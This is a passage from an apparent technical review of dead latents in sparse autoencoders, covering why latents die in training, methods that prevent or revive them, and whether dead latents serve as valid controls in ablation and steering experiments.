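Training therefore increases the activation only if dᵢ · r is greater than λ/2, and otherwise decreases it. Early in training, the decoder direction dᵢ is close to random, so dᵢ · r is typically about ‖r‖/√d. In GPT-2 small, where r has 768 entries, that is about 1/28 of the length of r. A penalty far too weak to suppress a latent whose direction aligns well with r may therefore still push the activation to zero while the direction is close to random. This fits Anthropic's tentative account of near-dead latents.

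Simon and colleagues tested this more directly by training ReLU SAEs on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They first subtracted the mean activation so that it wouldn't cause any latents to be dead at the start. They then tried four penalty strengths, and at the strongest, λ = 0.1, about 80% of latents died. All four started from the same point, so the stronger penalty must have caused the additional deaths. However, the result comes from one layer of one model, and 0.1 may be stronger than anyone would choose in practice.

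*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the sparsity penalty uniform across latents for the first 4,000 steps, to avoid killing latents while training is still noisy, and then phases in a separate penalty for each latent over 2,000 steps. This design choice is not a test of whether early sparsity pressure kills latents.

A weaker penalty does not always mean fewer dead latents. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. About 75% of the 1,024 latents in each SAE never fired on 50,000 inputs, which the paper tentatively attributes to too small a penalty. A possible reason is that the live latents left the others almost nothing to reconstruct. The activations had 128 entries, so 256 latents are enough to reconstruct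 any activation exactly, with one for positive values of each entry and one for negative values. About 256 latents were alive, and the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Once the live latents had reduced r to almost zero, even a small λ would push the others towards zero. The paper did not test this by varying the penalty, so other causes are possible.

### Competition between latents

TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but their latents compete for a fixed number of places. Wang and colleagues varied both the number of latents and k for the attention output of Llama's layer 15, and found these shares of dead latents after training:

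| k | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| 64 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| 128 | 15% | 26% | 37% |

More latents died when the dictionary was larger or k was smaller, since both increase competition for the active slots. At k = 32, quadrupling the dictionary raised the number of live latents only from about 5,100 to 8,400. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found more dead latents at low L0, which fits this pattern.

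The number of places per latent does not fully determine the share of latents that die, though. It is the same for k = 32 with 16,384 latents, k = 64 with 32,768 and k = 128 with 65,536, but the dead share falls from 69% to 55% to 37%. The TopK formula for initial deaths would give the same rate for all three, so the difference must come from something the formula leaves out, such as the uneven variance or what happens during training. These counts are from the end of training, so they do not show when the latents died.

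Simon and colleagues followed individual latents through training and saw competition kill some that had started out alive. On data with a large mean, the latents most aligned with the mean fire on every input and soon learn to reconstruct the mean. Their activations then shrink, which lowers the activation needed to enter the top k, so some silent latents start to fire. But the same downward pressure pushes the pre-activations of other latents below zero, where they get stuck, which Simon and colleagues call collateral death.

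In the artificial data, such deaths cancelled out about half of the gain from latents reaching the top k at γ = 20, and nearly all of it at γ = 30. The total number of dead latents can therefore look stable while many latents die and others revive. The same pattern appeared on AlphaFold3, ESM3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of dead-by-TopK latents fell by 79 percentage points, while that of dead-by-ReLU latents rose by 76. An offset mean thus causes deaths during training as well as before it.

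Competition may also explain why training does not make better use of the dictionary. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that the training loss has many spurious partial minima and links them to latents that no input activates. A partial minimum is a point where changing the encoder or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss, though changing both might. This explains why an inactive latent stays inactive, but not how it became inactive.

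### Learning rates and stale momentum

A high learning rate could plausibly kill latents, because one oversized step might push a latent's pre-activations below zero on every input, where it would get stuck. Simon and colleagues write that the learning rate alone can raise the share of dead latents from near zero to over 90%, whether or not the mean has been removed.

The learning rate probably affects how many latents die in some settings, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for an offset mean or a strong L1 penalty. The results cited to show that high learning rates kill latents do not support that claim. On artificial data with γ = 40, fewer than 6% of latents died at any learning rate, over a range of two orders of magnitude, after the mean was removed. Without that step, more than 84% were dead at every learning rate except the highest, so the highest rate seems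 to have done better, if anything. In other runs, very high rates reportedly led to more collateral death.

The optimizer can also cause oversized steps at a normal learning rate. Most SAEs train with Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. It moves the weight by the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second. While a latent is silent, its gradients are zero and both averages decay. With the decay rates that Wang and colleagues used (0.9 and 0.999), a latent that fires once after a very long silence has averages of 0.1g and 0.001g², where g is the new gradient. The weight then moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate. Even if the latent doesn't fire again, the weight keeps moving in the same direction, for a total of about 32 times the learning rate. This could easily make the latent silent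 again.

Researchers call this problem stale momentum. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes it in non-SAE networks with a TopK rule. Neurons kept dying under Adam and the related optimizer RMSProp after the rule took full effect, while plain gradient descent without momentum did better. For SAEs, the main evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained SAEs with about a million latents on attention outputs. Initializing the latents in high-variance directions still left many dead at that size. Fewer than 1% were dead when they also switched to a version of Adam that does not update a latent's weights or running averages while the latent is inactive. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because they tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and settled on a rate 50% higher for the new one, but the higher rate evidently did not kill many latents.

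## How dead latents are prevented and revived

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so that loss alone can't revive it. The earliest methods revived dead latents during training by overwriting their weights or by adding a second loss that gave them a gradient. More recent work relies more on choosing initial values that keep most latents alive from the first step.

### Resampling

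Bricken and colleagues paused training at a few fixed points and gave every dead latent new weights:

1. Find the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 training steps.
2. Measure the SAE's loss on a large random sample of inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Set the latent's decoder direction dᵢ to that input, rescaled to length one.
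5. Point the encoder vector wᵢ the same way, but make it only a fifth as long as the average live encoder vector. Set the encoder bias cᵢ to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for all of these weights.

The latent then detects something that the SAE reconstructs badly and adds it to the reconstruction. Squaring the loss makes sampling favor the worst-reconstructed inputs, so an input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen. Because the encoder vector is short, the latent fires weakly at first, which limits how much it can worsen reconstructions that were already good. Resetting the optimizer's running averages avoids the oversized steps that stale momentum can cause.

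A resampled latent can die again, and it is not resampled again until the next round. Anthropic found that more than half of the latents in very large SAEs could easily be dead even with resampling.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Anthropic proposed replacing resampling with ghost gradients, an extra loss term that sends a gradient to the dead latents at every step. It counted a latent as dead after 2 million tokens without firing. With r = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, the method works like this:

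1. Compute r and the ordinary reconstruction loss.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, using an exponential in place of ReLU. Their combined output is g = Σ exp(aᵢ)dᵢ.
3. Multiply g by s = ‖r‖/(2‖g‖), which makes it half as long as r.
4. Compute the squared error ‖r − sg‖².
5. Rescale this error to the same size as the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

Training treats both scale factors as constants when it computes gradients.

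The exponential lets the method update latents with negative pre-activations, because exp(aᵢ) is positive and has a positive slope everywhere, whereas ReLU is flat below zero. The gradient turns the decoder direction dᵢ towards the part of r that the dead latents don't yet match. It also changes wᵢ and cᵢ to raise the pre-activation on inputs where dᵢ would reduce the remaining error and lower it on the others.

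Anthropic makes the output g half as long as r so that the dead latents can usually reduce the error by producing more output, which means raising their pre-activations until the latents fire. But when all the dead pre-activations rise by the same small amount, the error falls only if g is within 60 degrees of r, so the decoder directions may have to turn first.

Anthropic reported that SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead latents, and often none. At the same number of live latents, these SAEs did at least as well as those trained with resampling. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the computation, but this was still worthwhile if more than half of the latents would otherwise be dead.

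In February 2024, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so they all received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, which suggests that some of the benefit did not come from reviving dead latents. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models, but made little difference in early experiments on larger models. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier techniques no longer gave meaningful improvements after bug fixes and other changes to training. Notes on the two earlier posts refer readers to the March post for Anthropic's revised view of ghost gradients.

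By April, Anthropic used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training. Its new recipe initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. Anthropic had tested this recipe on SAEs with up to a few million latents. In its much larger Claude 3 Sonnet SAE, however, most latents were dead.

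Simon and colleagues later tried ghost gradients on ReLU SAEs and found that they partly prevented deaths from a strong L1 penalty, but not deaths from an offset mean. They suspect that exp(aᵢ) is too small to provide a useful gradient when the mean pushes a pre-activation far below zero. The rescaling in step 3 should cancel any drop that all the dead latents share, so the problem probably affects latents whose pre-activations are much lower than those of the other dead latents. A latent whose pre-activation is 10 lower than another's contributes about 22,000 times less to g, and its gradient is smaller by the same factor.

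### AuxK and matched starting directions

Gao and colleagues combined an auxiliary loss, AuxK, with a change to the SAE's starting weights. Anthropic has described AuxK as a variant of ghost gradients, and the two do share the idea of asking dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. AuxK uses only the dead latents with the largest pre-activations. If T is the set of the top k_aux dead latents on a given input, the loss is

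r̂ = Σ max(0, aᵢ)dᵢ, summed over the latents in T

L = ‖r‖² + α‖r − r̂‖²

Simon and colleagues set α to 1/32. For a dead latent in T, the second term gives these gradients:

∂L/∂dᵢ = −2α max(0, aᵢ)(r − r̂)

∂L/∂aᵢ = −2α dᵢ · (r − r̂) if aᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

If the pre-activation is positive, AuxK turns the decoder direction towards the remaining error and changes wᵢ and cᵢ so that the latent fires more strongly where this would reduce the error. These updates can help revive a dead-by-TopK latent. If the pre-activation is negative, both gradients are zero, so AuxK helps a dead-by-ReLU latent no more than the ordinary loss does.

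Leaving out the ReLU would not be a good fix, because the latent would then have a gradient that often pushed it further from firing. The latent would contribute a negative amount, and training could reduce the error by pointing it away from r and making that amount more negative.

The change to the starting weights is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts with wᵢ pointing along dᵢ. To see why this helps, take a single latent with dᵢ and wᵢ of length one, and write y = x − b. If wᵢ = dᵢ, the latent's activation is zᵢ = dᵢ · y, and adding it to the reconstruction changes the squared error from ‖y‖² to

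‖y − zᵢdᵢ‖² = ‖y‖² − zᵢ²

The error falls whenever the latent fires. If wᵢ and dᵢ are unrelated random directions, dᵢ · y averages zero, so firing increases the error by zᵢ² on average. Training then pushes the activation down, perhaps to zero, before dᵢ becomes useful. When many latents are active at once, their contributions overlap, so the error is not guaranteed to fall, but the latents still start with a better chance of being useful than they would with unrelated directions.

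Matching the directions does not prevent the dead latents caused by an offset mean. The encoder vectors still point in random directions, and latents whose vectors point away from the mean start out dead.

### What researchers use now

AuxK is still in use. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso included an auxiliary loss in their 2026 benchmark of TopK-style SAEs and noted that standard L1 SAEs usually don't have one. By January 2025, Anthropic had moved to JumpReLU SAEs and a different method of keeping latents alive, based on the encoder bias.

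Anthropic first draws random decoder directions and sets the encoder to a scaled-down transpose of the decoder. It then runs a sample of data through the encoder and chooses each latent's bias cᵢ so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs, where m is the number of latents. In an SAE with 1 million latents, each latent initially fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 latents fire on each input.

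Adding cᵢ removes the effect of the mean without estimating it. Suppose a latent's pre-activation before adding cᵢ is normally distributed with a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 1. It exceeds about −7.7 on 1% of inputs, so cᵢ is 7.7 plus the latent's threshold. For a latent with a mean of +10 and the same standard deviation, cᵢ is −12.3 plus its threshold. Both then fire on 1% of inputs. The method should also work for latents with very little variance, because a JumpReLU latent fires whenever it exceeds its own threshold, regardless of how it ranks against other latents.

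Anthropic also adds what it calls a pre-act loss, a small penalty on latents that don't fire. Written with the pre-activation aᵢ and threshold θᵢ, it is

L_P = λ_P Σ max(0, θᵢ − aᵢ)‖dᵢ‖

(Anthropic's own formula has the latent's output where aᵢ stands here. That version would give the encoder of a silent latent no gradient, and the name suggests that Anthropic means the pre-activation.)

The penalty raises cᵢ by the same amount on every silent token, however far the latent is below its threshold, so it should reach latents that AuxK can't. It also moves wᵢ towards the average input on which the latent is silent. It shortens the decoder vector slightly but doesn't change its direction, so it can make a latent fire without making it useful. Making the latent useful is left to the reconstruction loss. Anthropic sets λ_P to only 3 × 10⁻⁶, because almost every latent is silent on almost every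 token and the small updates add up.

Anthropic calls the pre-act loss extremely helpful and thinks the bias initialization is important, but says it has not tested each choice extensively. It gives no comparison of death rates for either one.

### Why training alone is slow

An SAE can in principle correct for an offset mean by itself, because its bias b can learn the mean μ. Simon and colleagues measured how long this takes, mostly on artificial activations, where they could set γ (the size of the mean relative to the variation) and freeze parts of the SAE. Their longest runs lasted 2 million steps, or about 8 billion samples, compared with 100,000 steps for their default run on real activations.

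At γ = 20, the number of dead-by-TopK latents dropped sharply within about 200,000 steps, and adding AuxK or freezing the bias made little difference to the timing. The number of dead-by-ReLU latents fell much more slowly and had not reached zero after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, latents that started dead-by-ReLU never recovered.

The bias was the bottleneck because it approached the mean slowly when γ was large. When γ was 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. When γ was about 20, it had reached only 90% after 2 million steps. When γ was 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% after the same number of steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead at the end.

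Part of the reason is that the bias has to change much more than the encoder weights. Suppose one entry of the activation vector averages 1,000. Changing a latent's weight on that entry by 0.001 changes its pre-activation by 1, so the latents can adapt to the mean with tiny weight changes, while the bias has to change by the full 1,000. Adam moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, the highest that Simon and colleagues tried, the bias would need about a million steps even if it always moved in the right direction.

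The bias doesn't always reach the mean, because the live latents learn to reconstruct the mean first. Once they have, the error that was pulling the bias towards the mean mostly disappears. Simon and colleagues tested this by freezing all the other weights at γ = 20. The bias then reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps, compared with only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

The time to recover therefore depends on the absolute size of the mean as well as on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3, a protein model, both have a γ of about 15, and the autoencoders trained on them both started with about 98% of latents dead. The mean is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in that layer of ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3 and 83% on ESM3. The 72% given earlier for AlphaFold3 comes from runs with auxiliary losses and a choice of learning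 rates, which probably explains the difference. On three real models that Simon and colleagues followed more closely, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the distance to the mean after 100,000 steps.

AuxK reduced the number of dead-by-ReLU latents, even though it gives them no gradient and did not make the bias learn faster. It did this mostly by preventing collateral death, in which latents fall below zero while the live ones are reducing their activations. AuxK gives dead-by-TopK latents a gradient during this period, which keeps many of them above zero. It prevented almost all collateral death for γ between 5 and 20, but almost none at γ = 30, where most dead-by-ReLU latents had been dead from the start.

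AuxK gave mixed results at very high γ. In one run at γ = 40, it reduced the number of dead latents to nearly zero after about 800,000 steps. In the learning-rate experiment at the same γ, which used 8,192 latents, most latents stayed dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest. Dictionary size or training length may explain the difference, but even in the better run, AuxK took a long time to fix a problem that a different starting bias avoids.

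### Starting the bias at the mean

Since the bias has to end up near the mean, it makes sense to start it there. With b = μ, the pre-activation is

aᵢ = wᵢ · (x − μ) + cᵢ

The constant shift is gone, so it no longer causes any latent to start out dead. Removing the shift this way is equivalent to subtracting the mean from the data and adds no computation when the SAE runs.

Simon and colleagues tested these methods on layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8. Without treatment, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training. With AuxK, the share levelled off at about 25%. With mean-centering, it started near zero and stayed there. On artificial data, a γ of 8 is low enough for most latents to recover without help, so the untreated SAE probably did poorly because the mean of real activations is much larger in absolute size.

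Bricken and colleagues had already started the bias at the activation mean in 2023, but Anthropic's April 2024 recipe started it at zero. Gao and colleagues also centered their activations, but gave little explanation beyond saying that it helps training. Simon and colleagues add an explanation of when centering matters. On GPT-2 and Pythia, where γ is low, it changed very little, which may be why researchers working on language models could drop it without noticing a difference.

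How one estimates the center can matter a lot. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. The ordinary mean minimizes the total squared distance instead, so a few tokens with enormous activations can pull it far from where most tokens are. The two agreed closely in 15 of 19 models. In the other four, Simon and colleagues picked the layer where the choice made the biggest difference and measured the share of latents that were dead before training:

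| Model and layer | No centering | Ordinary mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B, layer 3 | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT, layer 16 | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four cases, centering on the ordinary mean was worse than not centering. The geometric median takes little compute, and 500 tokens were enough to estimate it.

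Mean-centering also reduced dead latents in JumpReLU SAEs. On the vision model DINOv2-L, it cut the share of dead latents from 62.8% to zero at about the intended sparsity. It also produced zero dead latents on AlphaFold3 and the DNA model Evo1, but those SAEs had more than 640 latents active per input when the target was 64. A low death rate can be misleading in such cases, because dead latents are easy to avoid when an SAE isn't sparse.

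### Whitening and Active Subspace Initialization

Centering is not enough for activations that vary along only a few directions, such as Evo1's. Simon and colleagues fix this with PCA whitening, which rotates the centered activations so that each entry corresponds to one principal component, then divides each entry by its standard deviation. Every direction then has the same variance, so no latent has an advantage because of its direction.

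Whitening left no dead latents at initialization in any of the 19 models, including Evo1, where 73% were dead after centering alone. Rescaling the original entries to equal variance, without the rotation, only reduced this to 49%, because the entries stayed correlated. Full whitening may not be necessary, since raising each component's variance to a power of about 0.4 (1 changes nothing and 0 is full whitening) was enough to remove the dead latents on Evo1.

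The drawback is that whitening changes the SAE's objective. A component with a thousand times the variance of another originally matters a thousand times as much to the reconstruction loss, but whitening makes them count equally. The SAE then has to use latents for directions in which the model's activations hardly vary, which could be wasteful or could uncover rare but important features. Simon and colleagues cite work by Saraswatula and Klindt in which whitening improved SAE features on a standard benchmark. The decoder directions also belong to the rescaled space, so a researcher has to undo the whitening before using one to steer the model.

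Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data and the loss alone and changes only the starting weights. Wang and colleagues compute the singular value decomposition of a sample of activations and keep the d_init directions with the most variation, as the columns of a matrix V. They draw random decoder directions, stack them as the rows of a matrix W_D, and project them onto the chosen directions:

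W_D ← W_D V Vᵀ

The encoder starts as the transpose of the result, so every latent detects and writes in directions that the data use. The bias needs no special treatment. Together with the modified Adam, this initialization cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in the paper's largest SAEs on Llama's attention outputs.

These attention outputs still vary in well over a thousand directions, which leaves plenty of room for different latents. Simon and colleagues studied much more extreme cases, with effective ranks between 3 and 31. The default d_init of 768 did not help much there, because one dominant component remained inside the chosen subspace and the competition was as uneven as before. On Evo1, only a d_init of 1 or 2 produced few dead latents, but this starts all 8,192 latents on a single line or plane, and a dictionary whose latents all lie in a plane is not much better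 than one with dead latents.

For activations as concentrated as Evo1's, whitening is therefore the better choice. For moderately low-rank activations such as attention outputs, Active Subspace Initialization works well and avoids the side effects on the loss.

### Are the additional latents useful?

Having fewer dead latents is of little use if the revived ones represent nothing. Revived latents do seem to help with reconstruction, since Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with many dead latents had substantially higher error. But reconstruction is not the main purpose of an SAE, and adding almost any direction can reduce the error a little.

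Artificial data offer a cleaner test because the true directions are known. At γ = 40, Simon and colleagues found the learned direction closest to each true one and averaged the cosine similarities. The average was 0.97 with mean-centering and 0.38 without it. An average of 1 would mean the SAE had found every direction exactly.

On real activations, they counted how many known biological concepts each SAE captured. They took 187 annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins, and counted a concept as captured if at least one latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the concept is present when the latent predicts it) and recall (how many instances of the concept the latent finds). For SAEs on layer 24 of ESM3 with k = 16, these were the counts:

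| Latents | Uncentered | Centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centered SAE with 2,048 latents captured 100 concepts, while an uncentered SAE four times its size captured 73. This is good evidence that at least some of the additional live latents represent something real, and that keeping latents alive works better than making the dictionary larger.

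However, the evidence comes from only one layer of one model. Simon and colleagues selected the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because earlier work on ESM2, a related protein model, had found at least moderately good matches for them, so the count provides little information about the other 646. One good latent is enough to capture a concept, so the count also provides no information about the thousands of latents that match no concept on the list. The table compares centering with no treatment, so it doesn't show whether latents that AuxK keeps alive are any worse.

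The same study also measured monosemanticity across the whole dictionary, using a separate model to score how similar the inputs that most strongly activate a latent are to one another. In an uncentered ESM3 SAE with 8,192 latents, about 1,400 were alive, and about that many had a score above zero. With centering, nearly all were alive, but only about 5,000 had a score above zero. The number with a score above 0.5 roughly doubled, while the number of live latents rose almost sixfold. Centering therefore produced more coherent latents, but they made up a smaller share of the live ones.

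An SAE with fewer dead latents can still be worse. On the same ESM3 layer, Simon and colleagues normalized each activation vector to a fixed length instead of centering it. This reduced the share of dead latents from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained on untreated activations.

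## What a dead latent can serve as a control for

Some SAEs still have dead latents at the end of training. Whether a latent that never fires works as a negative control depends on the intervention. Ablating it usually changes nothing, so the control can't fail. Steering with it adds a nonzero vector to the activations, which could have almost any effect. Both statements follow from the definition of an SAE, not from experiments.

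### Ablating a dead latent

Ablating a latent usually means subtracting its contribution zᵢdᵢ and leaving the rest of the activation alone, as in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026). A latent that is zero on every token contributes nothing, so ablating it doesn't change the output. This would happen with any dead latent in any model, so it provides no evidence about the latent under test. Suppose ablating a "French" latent lowers a model's accuracy on French text by 5 points, and ablating a dead latent doesn't change it. Ablating any other active latent might also have lowered accuracy by 5 points.

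*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) gets the same result in more steps. It sets the latent to zero, decodes, and adds back the original reconstruction error r = x − x̂, which gives x̂ − zᵢdᵢ + r = x − zᵢdᵢ.

The outcome is different if the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation and the error is not added back. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) intervenes on an image classifier in this way. The classifier then runs on

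x′ = x̂ − zᵢdᵢ = x − r − zᵢdᵢ

If an ablation replaces the activation x with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus the latent's contribution, ablating a dead latent leaves x − r, where r is the reconstruction error. Any change in the output then comes from that error. The ablation serves as a control, like a sham operation in which a surgeon makes the incision but leaves out the treatment. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of images normally, 84% after a dead latent is ablated, and 82% after the latent under test is ablated. Reconstruction error accounts for 11 of the 13 points lost, and removing the latent accounts for the other 2.

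A researcher does not need a dead latent for this, because encoding and decoding the activation without changing any latent gives exactly the same vector as zeroing a dead one. The aircraft study includes that baseline. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) ran a similar check on SDXL Turbo, an image generator, by replacing one block's contribution with its SAE reconstruction on 100 prompts. The images changed only slightly, but the paper still added or subtracted directions instead of using the reconstruction, so that reconstruction errors could not affect its results.

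The effect of ablating a dead latent also depends on the baseline:

| Activation after the ablation | Baseline | Effect of ablating a dead latent |
|---|---|---|
| x − zᵢdᵢ | x | none |
| x̂ − zᵢdᵢ | x | damage from reconstruction error |
| x̂ − zᵢdᵢ | x̂ | none |

Ablating a dead latent should have no effect, so it is still a useful test of the code. If the output changes, either the latent fired after all or the code has a bug, such as editing the wrong latent. In experiments that sample text at random, the outputs will differ anyway, and the size of the difference shows how much variation to expect from chance.

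Silent latents can also end up in a control by accident. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares its targeted latents with the same number of random ones. This isn't enough if the random latents come from the whole dictionary, because most of them will be silent on any given token. In a TopK SAE with 8,192 latents and k = 64, a random set of 16 contains on average 0.125 active latents per token. Ablating that set would do nothing on most tokens, so a targeted set of 16 active latents would look specific by comparison even if it weren't.

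### Steering with a dead latent

Steering adds αdᵢ to the activation whether or not the latent fires, and clamping a dead latent to a value v adds vdᵢ. Neither change depends on the encoder. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) saves computation by not running the SAE, since steering reduces to adding the decoder direction once the reconstruction error is added back.

Steering with a dead latent is a real control because it could also produce the effect being tested. Like steering with a random vector, it tests whether any perturbation of the same size would have that effect, but not whether any live latent would.

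This applies only to steering that adds a direction. Some studies instead multiply the latent's activation, and a dead latent stays at zero whatever the multiplier. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of models that control robots, notes that its multiplicative steering can't activate an inactive latent. MacMillan and Ouellette steered GraphCast's forecast of Hurricane Ida by multiplying the activation of a tropical-cyclone latent by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Higher factors produced a stronger storm and lower ones a weaker storm. The same procedure on a dead latent would have left the forecast unchanged, whether or not the cyclone latent was specific to cyclones.

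Choosing the strength is a problem even when the steering is additive, because researchers usually base it on the latent's own activations:

- *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, tests clamping a latent to a multiple of its maximum activation.
- *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) also sets its steering strength as a multiple of the latent's maximum.
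- *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) spaces its intervention values evenly between minus and plus the maximum.

A dead latent's maximum is zero, so all of these rules give it a strength of zero. The researcher has to take a strength from a live latent, most obviously the one under test. One strength may not be enough, because live latents differ in the strength they need. In the crosscoder study, which steered a chat version of Google's Gemma 2, one latent made the model refuse a request for cheese-making instructions when steered at its maximum activation, while another worked best at five times its maximum. *Many Are My Names* (2026) calls its own peak-based strength a conventional heuristic. Comparing the two directions over a range of strengths avoids relying on that heuristic.

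Other rules for setting the steering strength do not need a peak activation. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* makes the strength proportional to the length of the activation vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, adjust the strength for each latent until the model's first attempts at an answer average 30 out of 100 for relevance. Calibrating a dead latent this way would make it about as disruptive as the tested latent. The researcher could then compare what the outputs are about, but not how much each direction disrupts them.

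### What a dead latent's direction contains

A dead latent's decoder direction depends on how the latent was initialized and what happened to it during training, so it is not necessarily random. The possibilities below follow from the training methods, but we can't tell from those methods how often each occurs in real SAEs.

A latent that was dead from the first step and was never updated by an auxiliary loss still has its initial direction. With ordinary initialization, this direction is close to a random vector. But if the encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder and the activations have a large mean, the latents that start out dead-by-ReLU are those whose encoder and decoder directions point slightly away from the mean. For activations with 384 entries and an outlier severity of 15, these directions should have an average cosine similarity of about −0.05 with the mean, compared with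 zero for random vectors.

Some initialization methods produce a stronger bias. Active Subspace Initialization starts every decoder direction inside the subspace where the activations vary most. If the SAE was trained on whitened activations, undoing the whitening stretches each direction towards the highest-variance components. Either way, even an untrained latent points in a direction that the model uses more than most.

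A dead latent that fired earlier in training may have a fully learned direction, which changes little after the latent stops firing. If a latent learned to represent French and then lost its place in the top k to a better French latent, steering with the dead latent could still make the model write French.

A resampled latent that dies again before learning anything else still has the direction of a real activation.

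AuxK is the most serious concern because it trains dead latents on the error left by the live ones, so a dead latent may represent something real that the rest of the dictionary lacks. A dead-by-ReLU latent gets no gradient from AuxK, so it is a safer control than a dead-by-TopK latent, provided it learned nothing before it died.

### Silent latents that still steer

A latent can fail to fire on inputs that match its direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this on a toy model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The model dropped 10 of the features and represented the other 22 well, each with a known direction. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the model's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose decoder direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it, so a latent pointing in exactly the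 opposite direction counted as a perfect match. Bal then presented each feature alone in 500 samples, recorded whether the matched latent fired, and measured the effect of ablating it.

In a deliberately poor SAE with k = 13, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired for their feature. Bal calls these matches causally inert. One had a cosine similarity of 0.92, above Bal's 0.90 threshold for counting a feature as recovered. In a better SAE with k = 4, only 2 of the 22 were inert, but both had similarities above 0.9999.

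The abstract presents the 17 out of 22, or 77%, as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the 22 include all matches, most of which did not pass. Bal later retrained both SAEs with a fully deterministic procedure. This time 18 features passed in the poor SAE, 3 of them inert, and recovery rose from about 11% of the features to 82%. Bal attributes the changed counts to the new procedure converging to different weights, but the change is so large that neither rate is reliable.

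The near-perfect inert matches arose because the toy model had stored some features as opposite directions along one line. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998, and the SAE learned a single latent for their line. The latent fired on every sample of feature 1, but feature 8 made its pre-activation negative, which the sparsity rule sets to zero. Ablating the latent therefore had no effect on feature 8. Steering with a negative multiple of the latent's direction, however, raised feature 8 about 310 times as much as it moved the other features on average. The retrained SAEs contained five such cases in total, with steering ratios from 143 to 310 and an ablation effect of zero in each.

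The latent in this example is silent for feature 8 but fires for feature 1, so it isn't dead, and the experiment doesn't show that dead latents contain meaningful directions. It does show the risk of checking too few inputs. A researcher who tested the latent only on samples of feature 8 would find it silent and might then choose it as a control for steering towards feature 8, where it would have a strong and specific effect.

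Bal attributes most of the 17 inert matches in the first run to a different cause, where a latent has roughly the right direction but its activation keeps falling outside the top k. This is closer to what might happen to a dead-by-TopK latent. But Bal measured whether each latent fired for its own feature, not whether it ever fired.

These results all come from one toy model, and the repeat used one training run per SAE. Bal also tried a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts with 8 positive and 8 negative prompts each. The true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from the difference between the average activations on the two sets of prompts, and lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5. Seven concepts met that threshold, and the matched latent never fired for one of them. With so few concepts, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 58%.

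### Dead latents in published controls

Few published experiments seem to use strictly dead latents as controls. The clearest example is a unit test in Bal's auditing software, not an experiment on a trained model. To pass, the software must report a firing rate of zero and an ablation effect of exactly zero for a latent that cannot fire. It reports both numbers because an ablation effect of zero alone could also mean that the latent fired but didn't matter.

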